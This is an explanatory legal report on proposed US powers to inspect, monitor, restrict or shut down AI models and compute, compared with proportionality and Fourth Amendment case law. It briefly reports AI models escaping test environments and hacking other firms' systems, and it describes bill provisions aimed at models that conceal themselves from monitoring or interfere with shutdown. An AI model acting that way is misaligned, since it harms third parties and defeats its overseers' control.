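# Legal limits on enforcement powers over AI compute and models

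## Which powers over AI compute and models are at issue?

Enforcement powers over artificial intelligence are the legal means by which officials learn about AI developers' activities and, where a law allows it, make them change or stop those activities. Most of the powers now in dispute apply to compute or to models. Compute means the chips, and the processing done on them, that companies use to train or run AI models. Developers of large models use tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings with large supplies of electricity and cooling. Training a model involves a vast number of arithmetic operations on those chips and produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the weights can be copied as easily as any other file.

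Regulators focus on compute because they can find it. Model weights fit on a portable drive, but chips are physical, expensive and countable, a handful of firms make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide from its power supplier. Computation can also be measured before a model exists, when nobody can yet test what it will be able to do. This is why lawmakers use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. American bills repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously at that speed would need just under four months. A threshold that high leaves out most universities and small firms. It is still a crude measure of danger, because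 it counts only computation, and better algorithms keep increasing the capability developers can get from the same number of operations.

The powers themselves fall into five kinds:

- **Demanding information.** Officials require a company to answer questions, file reports or hand over records.
- **Entering and inspecting.** Officials go into the data centre, or examine the model, themselves.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A device on a chip or a standing feed from a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing) records what happens when no inspector is present.
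- **Seizing or forfeiting property.** Seizure takes chips or files out of the owner's hands, perhaps for a time. Forfeiture is the permanent loss of property to the state because of its link to an offence.
- **Ordering a model restricted, shut down or destroyed.** The owner keeps the hardware but may not use the model, or must erase it.

A licensing regime, by contrast, forbids an activity unless a public authority has approved it, usually on conditions. A developer who could otherwise proceed until an official intervened must instead wait for approval, so an official can block the activity by doing nothing. The European Union has already enacted several of these powers in its AI Act, but in the United States they exist mostly as bills.

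### The events of summer 2026

The Trump administration has generally held that developers should share their models with the government voluntarily. ExecutiveGov reported that the president signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a process for developers to choose to show the government their frontier models, the most advanced ones, before public release. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released but includes national security measures.

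The same government still used compulsion that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that caused the developer Anthropic's two most powerful models to go offline. Officials had concluded that the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the directive was the wrong tool and complained that Washington had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

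In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four more services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got from outside evaluators' test environments into the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test's set-up gave the model internet access.

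The link between these events and the bills that followed is less clear than press coverage suggests. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, but a draft is dated 13 July. The incident probably prompted them to introduce a bill that was already nearly finished. The FRONTIER Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is dated 22 July and mentions no incident. The link is clearest for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced three weeks later. Sanders' office cited the July incidents by name.

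### Four bills and their thresholds

A fourth proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, predates the others. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 to set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Heaviest penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fine of at least $1 million a day | In Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025 |
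| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties on larger firms | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison | House bill, text dated 22 July 2026; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems that took over $100 million of compute, at firms earning $500 million a year from them | $20 million a day | Introduced in the House 23 July 2026; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and any "superintelligence" | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | In Senate Commerce and House Oversight committees |

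All four will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless members reintroduce them. Reintroduction seems likely for at least the superintelligence ban, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban on the agenda from the first day.

The thresholds differ in who may change them, which matters because they go out of date quickly. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Fine-tuning (further training of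 an existing model) counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years. The strictest duties apply only to "very large" developers, for which the revenue and spending figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets its threshold at $100 million of compute, measured at market price, rather than at a number of operations. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the threshold in operations rises even if the dollar figure stays the same. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year. Under the superintelligence ban, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the 10^25 figure annually.

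### What officials could do under each bill

All of the bills include demands for information, and those in S. 2938 are the most extensive. The bill would require developers to provide code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A demand for weights goes well beyond a demand for a report because it would give the Department of Energy a working copy of the product.

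The FRONTIER Act would mostly require developers to produce documents. Large developers would have to publish their plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for an independent audit of it each year, and send the Commerce Department a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Any developer above the threshold would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of weights or loss of control of a model. Each day of a violation could cost up to $1 million. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the Secretary could subpoena testimony and documents.

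Powers of entry are much more limited. Of the three older bills, only the Kill Switch Act expressly provides for on-site inspection. Once a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the Secretary must verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". (Telemetry is operating data that a system sends back automatically.) The bill sets out no warrant procedure for these inspections.

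Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could then ask for the full report and the material behind it, so the government may obtain a company's internal records without inspecting the company itself.

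Sources differ on whether the proposed superintelligence ban includes inspection powers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the text was introduced, lists monitoring but no inspection. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, which describes the bill as introduced, reports that the new department could inspect powerful models before release. The article mentions only inspection of models, which is different from a power to enter buildings.

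None of the four bills would give officials an immediate power to monitor chips continuously. S. 2938 comes closest by requiring the Secretary of Energy to send Congress, within 360 days, a framework that includes proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. Sanders and Casar want their department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" but do not say how. The FRONTIER Act provides for ongoing monitoring by licensed verifiers, but they would monitor a company's risk management, not signals from its processors.

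Forfeiture appears only in the superintelligence ban, and the evidence for it is second-hand. Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose assets and intellectual property associated with violations. The Hong Kong outlet HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, likewise describes confiscation of assets alongside forced dissolution. The sponsors' summary mentions only the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter. The agreement between the two press accounts is decent evidence, but neither explains what would link an asset to a violation, and forfeiture cases usually depend on that link. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch texts contain no seizure or forfeiture provisions. S. 2938 raises the more drastic possibility of nationalising AI systems, which is among the options the Department of Energy would have to develop for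 extreme cases.

The most inventive powers in the 2026 bills are orders against models. The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, any order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated list of lesser measures, starting with limits on a model's speed or its share of compute. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

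Covered incidents include concealment from a monitoring system, interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, but only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company could argue that the bill does not cover the incident that brought it publicity. The obvious reply is that a break-in at another firm is no longer part of the test, but the bill's text does not settle the question.

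Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act starts from risk, with no need for an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The procedure has two stages:

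1. A provisional order can rest on a preliminary determination, and can come without notice if the danger is too close. It lapses after 45 days at most, and sooner if a final order replaces it or if seven days pass after the Secretary rules on a hearing that the company requested. The company has 10 days to ask for that hearing, where the Secretary bears the burden of showing "adequate evidence".
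2. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and needs a fresh finding for each renewal. A federal court in Washington could set it aside only on limited grounds, chiefly that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one is issued, except on constitutional claims. Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a developer's model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, that would bar officials from repeating the June export-control directive for the same kind of reason.

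Only the superintelligence ban provides for destroying AI systems. The department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems. The Kill Switch Act would instead require a company to preserve the weights of a model it had shut down, so that investigators could study them. Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. The objection has force because HK01 lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the banned traits, and Sanders'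 office accuses current models of carrying them out.

The same bill is the only full licensing regime of the four. Developers would submit plans before development and need final approval before deployment, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department had staff and rules. S. 2938 comes close, because no one could deploy a covered system without taking part in the testing programme, but no official would have to approve the results. The FRONTIER Act requires registration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may develop or run a frontier model, but nobody has to approve the filing.

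### The rights these powers touch

Four groups of rights bear on these powers. Privacy comes first in American litigation over inspections, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures protects business premises and records, though less strongly than homes. Privacy rights apply to demands for information, entry and monitoring. Property rights apply when the state takes chips or forfeits assets, and arguably when it requires a company to surrender weights whose value depends on secrecy. The right to fair procedure, or due process, applies to orders that bind a company on delivery, before it has had a hearing. Speech rights are the most contested. They matter if weights or a model's outputs count as expression, because a law requiring approval before release would then restrain speech before it occurs. They also matter when a statute makes developers publish their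 own risk assessments.

United States federal law has no general rule that government action must be proportionate, so a court would test each power against the right it affects. The word "proportionate" in the Kill Switch Act would bind the Secretary of Homeland Security only because Congress had included it.

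## What do proportionality and least restrictive means require?

Unlike American courts, which test each power against the right it affects, courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union start from a single test, proportionality, which they apply to almost any restriction of a right. A judge works through four questions in order:

1. Legitimate aim: is the state pursuing a purpose that can justify limiting the right?
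2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: could the state achieve it as well with a measure that restricts the right less?
4. Fair balance: is the gain large enough to justify the cost to the right?

A measure that fails any one of the proportionality tests is unlawful. The necessity test is the requirement to use the least restrictive means. American courts sometimes impose this requirement too, but without the balancing test that follows it elsewhere. The idea comes from nineteenth-century German police law. The jurist Fritz Fleiner illustrated it by writing that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons.

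### A licence to open a pharmacy

German judges worked out much of the modern proportionality test in a dispute about licensing pharmacies. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958), usually called the Pharmacy judgment in English, concerned a Bavarian law that let the authorities license a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not damage the finances of neighbouring pharmacies. A fully qualified pharmacist could therefore be refused a licence because a town already had enough pharmacies. Article 12 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the freedom to choose and practise an occupation.

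The court sorted restrictions on occupations by how deeply they cut into that freedom:

- Rules on how people practise an occupation need only sensible reasons of the common good, as long as they are not excessively burdensome.
- Personal qualifications, such as training, must protect an important community interest and stay in proportion to the goal of competent practice.
- Conditions outside the applicant's control, such as a limit on numbers, are generally acceptable only to avert serious dangers to a paramount interest, and those dangers must be "provable or highly probable".

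The legislature must use the mildest level of restriction that works. It may move to a harsher one only if it can show a high probability that milder rules would not contain the danger. The judges especially distrusted conditions outside the applicant's control. They could not see how a competent newcomer would harm the public, and they suspected that the real purpose was to protect existing businesses. According to the headnotes on juraexamen.info, a German website for law students, they concluded that only a system without such conditions was constitutional for pharmacies.

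An AI licence could fall at any of these levels. A law that required trained staff and secure storage of model weights would resemble a qualification. A cap on the number of frontier developers would be a condition outside the applicant's control, and the suspicion about protecting established firms would fully apply. A duty to prove that a model is safe is harder to classify. The applicant can influence the result in principle, but if no existing method can prove safety, the developer is much like the pharmacist who could do nothing about his neighbours. If a company may enter the AI business freely and needs approval only for each very large training run, a German court would be more likely to treat the licence as a rule on practice and review it leniently. The Constitutional Court has also given legislatures more room since 1958 to forecast dangers themselves.

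### From Oakes to Fedesa

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows only limits on rights that the state can demonstrably justify, and the Supreme Court of Canada set out the test for this in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). David Oakes challenged a drug law under which anyone proved to possess a narcotic had to disprove an intention to traffic in it. The court accepted that curbing trafficking was important enough to limit a right. The law failed at suitability, which Canadian lawyers call rational connection, because possession of a small amount gives no good reason to infer an intention to traffic. If the law had passed that step, the state would still have had to show that it impaired the right "as little as possible" and that its effects were in proportion to its aim.

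A compute threshold depends on a similar inference, from the size of a training run to the danger of the resulting model. Canadian courts would probably still uphold it. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law as of December 2024, explains that the government need only show it is reasonable to suppose that a measure may further its goal. Judges have also relaxed the necessity step. Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test* notes that within months of the Oakes judgment, the Supreme Court stopped insisting on a precise line and began to allow legislatures a reasonable margin. The balancing step rarely decides a case. By the Department of Justice's count, the Supreme Court had struck down only one measure at that step after it passed all the earlier ones.

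The European Union's version is in Article 52(1) of its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary, and must genuinely serve a public interest that the Union recognises or protect other people's rights. The condition about essence, which has no counterpart in *Oakes*, bars a state from destroying the core of a right, however good its reasons. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* traces European judges' use of proportionality to 1956, well before the Charter existed.

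Courts may apply the proportionality test less strictly to legislation. The leading example is the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990). Makers of veterinary medicines and others challenged a directive that prohibited the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. They argued that science had shown the five hormones in dispute to be safe and that a ban would only create a black market. They also argued that advice to consumers would have been enough and that traders would suffer heavy losses for little public benefit.

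The judges restated the demanding rule that the legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures. But they added that in agricultural policy, where the treaty gave the legislature political responsibility, they would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The challengers had little chance under that standard. The court ordered no inquiry into the safety of the hormones, because national authorities had reached different conclusions about them and the legislature could act on that disagreement. It also accepted the legislature's view that labelling meat would not achieve the measure's aims, and held that those aims justified even substantial financial losses.

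The Court of Justice has since used the same lenient standard in other fields where legislators make complex political and economic choices. It reviews a law more strictly when the law seriously interferes with a right such as privacy, and in 2014 it invalidated a directive that made telecoms companies store their customers' traffic data. An EU rule on data centres could receive either kind of review, depending on whether the judges saw it mainly as business regulation or as surveillance.

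### The three American levels

American courts openly vary the test, using three levels of scrutiny that differ in how important the government's interest must be, how closely the law must fit that interest, and which side has the burden of proof.

| Level | Typical use | Interest needed | Fit needed | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Ordinary economic regulation | Any legitimate one | A conceivable rational link | Challenger |
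| Intermediate scrutiny | Speech rules that do not depend on content | Important | Reasonably close, but not the least restrictive means | Government |
| Strict scrutiny | Speech rules that depend on content | Compelling | Narrow tailoring, which for speech means the least restrictive means | Government |

U.S. courts usually review licensing laws under the rational basis test. The Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955) best explains why. An Oklahoma law barred opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription from an ophthalmologist or optometrist, so an optician could not put a customer's old lenses into new frames without one. The lower court had found this pointless, since an optician could measure a broken lens with ordinary equipment and copy it.

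The Supreme Court accepted that the Oklahoma law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases" and upheld it anyway. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that legislators might have thought opticians needed a prescription often enough to justify requiring one every time, or that every change of frames was a useful occasion for an eye examination. Nobody had to show that the legislators had actually thought this. The court also allowed the law's exemption for sellers of ready-made glasses, because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time. Douglas wrote that people who disliked the result should go to the polls.

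The American judges in *Lee Optical* declined to examine whether the law was needed, whereas the German judges in the Pharmacy judgment three years later examined the need for a licensing rule and suspected that it protected established traders. Under *Lee Optical*, Congress could require approval for training runs above 10^26 operations even though that number is only a crude measure of danger. It could also exempt firms below a revenue floor, as the FRONTIER Act does for most of its duties. A challenger could not win by describing a better-designed and less burdensome law.

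A different test applies if the law restricts speech because of its content. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), cable companies had scrambled adult channels imperfectly, so pictures or sound sometimes leaked into the homes of people who had not paid for them. Congress told operators to block the channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most chose the night hours, although between 30 and 50 per cent of the viewing of adult channels took place before 10 p.m.

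Another section of the same statute already let any household ask for free blocking. The government replied that fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers had asked. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw three possible explanations. Household blocking might not work, customers might not have heard of it, or the leaks might not bother people much. Only the first would have saved the law, and the government had to prove it. The evidence fitted the first and third equally well, and Kennedy wrote that "the tie goes to free expression". Four justices dissented, accepting the test but disagreeing about the result, so judges can reach different conclusions even under the strictest standard.

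Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the internet in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). The Child Online Protection Act threatened commercial websites with fines and prison for posting material harmful to minors, but gave a defence to sites that checked ages, for example by credit card. The challengers proposed filtering software on home computers instead. The majority thought filters restricted less speech, since an adult could turn them off, and probably worked better, since one witness estimated that 40 per cent of the material came from foreign sites, which the Act did not reach. A commission that Congress had created to compare the options had scored filters at 6.5 or 7.4 for effectiveness, depending on the type, against 5.5 for credit-card checks. The government pointed out that filters made mistakes, but it had to show that they were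 less effective than the Act, and it had not done so.

The decision only kept a temporary injunction in place and sent the case back for trial, but the Act never took effect. The result depended on strict scrutiny, as a 2025 Supreme Court ruling showed. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and upheld it without making Texas prove that filters would work less well. For AI, whether a state must look for milder alternatives may therefore depend on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. Legislators can also impose that duty on their own governments by statute, as Congress did in 1993 for burdens on religious exercise and Montana has done, in similar terms, for restrictions on computing.

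### When is an alternative good enough?

In the textbook European account, an alternative counts only if it works equally well. Feshti and Golemi, writing about European Commission decisions, say the Commission should choose the least restrictive of the equally suitable instruments. Read literally, this favours intrusive powers, because an on-site inspection will nearly always reveal a little more than a written request, and any small gain in effectiveness rules out every milder option.

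In Canada, a less harmful alternative need not achieve the law's aim to exactly the same degree, according to the Department of Justice Canada. The state must show that no less harmful means would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". But the department's guide also states that governments need not accept less effective options and may choose from a range of reasonable ones. These statements are in tension, and a judge considering an alternative that is 90 per cent as effective as the law could cite either one to accept or reject it. Under American strict scrutiny, the alternative must be at least as effective as the law, which resembles the European rule, but the government loses if the alternative's effectiveness is unknown.

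The result of a necessity test also depends heavily on how the state describes its aim. The hormone directive survived partly because it aimed to remove barriers to trade as well as protect health, and labels could not do both. An AI law that aims to "inspect all large data centres" has, by definition, no alternative to inspection, but one that aims to prevent unlicensed training has several. Canadian courts do not allow a government to define its objective as the means it has chosen, and it is hard to see how a necessity test could work without that rule.

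Challengers may point to a less restrictive law that has not been enacted. In *Playboy*, the government complained that the lower court had relied on a hypothetical, better-publicised form of household blocking. Justice Kennedy answered that the government had to prove even the improved version ineffective. In *Ashcroft*, the government argued that filters were not a real alternative because Congress could not force anyone to use them, and the Supreme Court replied that Congress could encourage their use. The alternative must still be available in some practical sense, so a monitoring chip that engineers have only sketched would be a weak argument against an inspection that officials could carry out next month.

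A milder measure may also cost the state more. Canadian courts have not traditionally accepted cost or administrative convenience alone as a reason to limit a right, though the Department of Justice Canada notes an exception for a genuine fiscal crisis. A regulator with six inspectors for forty data centres would therefore do better to argue that a milder measure would fail than that it would be expensive.

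Uncertainty about the danger matters as much as uncertainty about the alternatives, and courts differ widely on how much evidence of danger they require. The Pharmacy judgment requires a provable or highly probable danger for the harshest restrictions. In *Playboy*, the government's evidence was insufficient. An expert had estimated that 39 million homes could receive leaked signals, but the government had never surveyed how many did, and it could document only a handful of complaints over sixteen years. Canadian judges expect scientific evidence where it exists and will otherwise accept a reasoned apprehension of harm. In *Fedesa*, disagreement among governments was sufficient, and EU law has since developed this approach into the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before the science is settled. Under *Lee Optical*, legislators need no evidence.

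A state defending an AI law could now cite as evidence the break-ins of summer 2026, which show that models can escape during testing and attack other companies' systems. The break-ins are much weaker evidence of a risk of mass casualties, which the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent. A court that required highly probable danger would have to decide how far to extrapolate from the break-ins to that risk.

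Evidence also goes out of date. When *Ashcroft* reached the Supreme Court, the findings about filtering were five years old, and the number of internet hosts had since grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. The majority treated this as a reason to send the case back for fresh evidence. The problem would be worse in litigation over AI monitoring, since a method that did not exist when Congress voted could be cheap and reliable by trial.

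### An invented example: checking a data centre

This example is invented, including the numbers. A state requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations and wants to check a data centre of 30,000 chips, whose owner rents them to a single AI developer. At 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could reach the threshold in just under 39 days. The state considers four methods. Its experts estimate each method's chance of catching an unlicensed run and score its intrusiveness from 0 to 10.

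| Method | Chance of catching an unlicensed run | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports by the developer | 40% | 1 |
| Usage logs from the provider | 75% | 3 |
| On-chip metering, which counts operations continuously | 90% | 5 |
| Monthly on-site inspection | 95% | 9 |
| Self-reports and logs together | 85% | 4 |
| Logs and metering together | 97.5% | 8 |

The last two rows assume that the methods fail independently and that their intrusion adds up. Logs miss 25 runs in 100 and meters miss 10, so the two together would miss 2.5.

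Self-reports pass every test, and provider logs very probably do too. Germany's constitutional court ruled on a comparable measure in 2010. According to headnotes published in the German Law Archive's *Public Law*, it held that requiring private telecoms companies to store traffic data for six months, without any suspicion, was not in itself unconstitutional, but it struck down the statute for its weak safeguards. The more intrusive methods are disputed.

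| Test | On-chip metering | Monthly inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Lawful | Lawful |
| EU review of legislation under *Fedesa* | Lawful | Lawful |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| *Oakes* | Probably lawful | Doubtful |
| Equal-effectiveness necessity | Lawful | Unlawful if logs and metering do as well together |
| Strict scrutiny | Lawful if the state proves its figures | Unlawful unless the state proves that logs and metering do worse |

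Rational-basis review and *Fedesa* both uphold inspection because neither requires anyone to justify the last five percentage points. An American court would still decide separately whether the entry itself was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Under *Oakes*, a judge might find that metering, at 90 per cent, already achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner. Inspection would then fail without any need to consider combinations of measures, unless the judge deferred to the legislature because the subject was technical.

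The equal-effectiveness test of necessity gives the oddest result. If the court compares single methods, inspection is lawful, because nothing else reaches 95 per cent. If it allows combinations, inspection fails the test, because logs and metering together catch more and intrude slightly less. That second result assumes that the two methods fail independently. Metering misses 10 out of 100 unlicensed runs, so the logs must catch at least half of those 10 for the combination to match inspection. They might not, because a developer who can fool a meter can probably also disguise its workload in the provider's records. If the same runs escape both methods, the combination is no better than metering alone.

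If nobody has tested whether the milder combination would do worse, the state loses under strict scrutiny because it has to prove that point. On the same facts, the state wins under *Fedesa* because the challenger has to show an obvious mistake.

Two changes to the example would reverse some of these answers. If the installed chips have no meters and nobody can add them, the best remaining alternative is self-reports and logs at 85 per cent, and inspection becomes much easier to defend everywhere. The intrusion scores are even easier to dispute. An inspector visits for a day, while a meter records every hour of the year, so a court that cared most about constant surveillance might swap the two scores. Inspection would then be both milder and more effective than metering, and metering would be unlawful under a strict necessity test.

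Necessity compares ways of achieving a fixed aim, so the result doesn't depend on whether an unlicensed run would produce a harmless chatbot or a weapon. That danger is considered at the balancing step. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the developer attempts an unlicensed run. Monthly inspection catches five more runs per hundred attempts than metering does, which means one extra run caught every thousand years, or every 12,000 visits. If one unlicensed run in a hundred led to a catastrophe, officials would make 1.2 million visits for each catastrophe they prevented. That would be very hard to justify for a catastrophe that injured 50 people, but might be easy to justify for one that killed millions. Inspections would be easier still to justify if officials made them only when a meter reading or a log gave them a reason to, because far fewer visits would be wasted.

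## When may inspectors enter a data centre or examine a model?

A law ordering monthly visits to a hypothetical data centre of 30,000 chips would easily pass rational-basis review, but each visit would still be a search under the Fourth Amendment. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has presumed that officials need a warrant to search business premises, even just to check compliance with regulations. The main exception covers closely regulated industries, where regulation is so heavy that courts allow some inspections without a warrant. Frontier AI does not fall within this exception today. Congress could probably bring it in, but officials would still have to show why getting a warrant would not work.

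### The ordinary rule

In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Supreme Court sided with a health official who wanted to look for rats in a private house without a warrant. It overruled *Frank* eight years later in *Camara v. Municipal Court*. Roland Camara was living on the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building, contrary to its occupancy permit, and refused several times to admit housing inspectors. The city prosecuted him, but the Court held that he had a right to refuse. Judge Hartz summarised the Court's reasoning in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024): without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. In the companion case *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a warehouse owner who had refused a fire inspection.

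An administrative warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. For a criminal warrant, police must show probable cause to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime. For an administrative warrant, officials need only show that the inspection fits reasonable standards, such as the time since the last visit or the type of building, and they need not suspect the owner of anything. If a statute told officials to inspect every data centre above a certain size once a year, the judge would check that the data centre was large enough and that a year had passed since its last inspection. In an emergency, officials may be able to enter without a warrant.

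In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the government argued that workplace safety inspections should be exempt from the warrant rule. An inspector had asked to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm without a warrant or any complaint against the firm. The government said businesses would fix or hide hazards while an inspector went to get a warrant. The justices replied that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner, and that most owners would let inspectors in without one. They also objected that the statute let inspectors in the field decide when to search and whom.

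Officials can therefore inspect almost any business if a judge approves first. The dispute over closely regulated industries is only about when they may inspect without that approval.

### Four industries and a refusal

The exception to the warrant requirement began with alcohol inspections. Federal agents broke the lock on a New York caterer's liquor storeroom and took bottles they suspected had been refilled illegally. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted that liquor inspectors needed no warrant, because such inspections were older than the Fourth Amendment. The agents still lost, because the statute let the government fine an owner who refused entry but did not let agents break in.

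The Court relied less on history in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A federal agent had a pawnbroker who was licensed to sell guns open his storeroom, and found two sawn-off rifles. Federal gun controls were much newer than liquor laws, but the Court thought inspections were crucial to preventing violent crime. It reasoned that inspectors needed surprise because guns, unlike faults in a building, are easy to hide quickly. It added that a dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that inspectors will come.

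*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned a law that required inspections of underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, without notice. A quarry company objected that the federal government had regulated stone quarries only since 1966. The Court replied that a test based only on how long an industry had been regulated would be absurd, because officials could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. It gave more weight to how pervasive and regular the regulation was.

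In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a car junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The state's inspection provision was only three years old. The Court accepted it partly because 38 other states had similar laws, and partly because it saw car junkyards as a new branch of the second-hand trade, in which New York had allowed such inspections for at least 140 years. It then set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

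- **Substantial interest.** The government has a substantial interest in the regulatory scheme.
- **Necessity.** Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the scheme work.
- **Substitute for a warrant.** The law tells owners what to expect and limits inspectors' discretion, so that it does the work of a warrant.

The Court has refused to extend the exception only once since then. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and officers could arrest an operator who refused. The justices struck down the requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). They said the Court had found only four industries to be closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. They reasoned that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and that hotels follow the same kind of rules on licences,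 taxes and hygiene as many other businesses.

*Patel* also confirmed that the owner of a business outside the exception must have a chance of precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker can review an inspection demand before the owner faces punishment for refusing it. An officer who fears that records will disappear can guard them until the hearing.

### Does the exception need history, danger or a detailed scheme?

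Lower courts disagree on what could make an industry the fifth to count as closely regulated. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs on his Kansas homestead. State inspectors could arrive unannounced, and the state charged $200 if nobody let them in within 30 minutes. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kansas and five other states, revived his lawsuit over these inspections in June 2024. Judge Hartz, writing for the court, used four factors: the history of warrantless inspections, the extent and intrusiveness of the regulation, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if unregulated.

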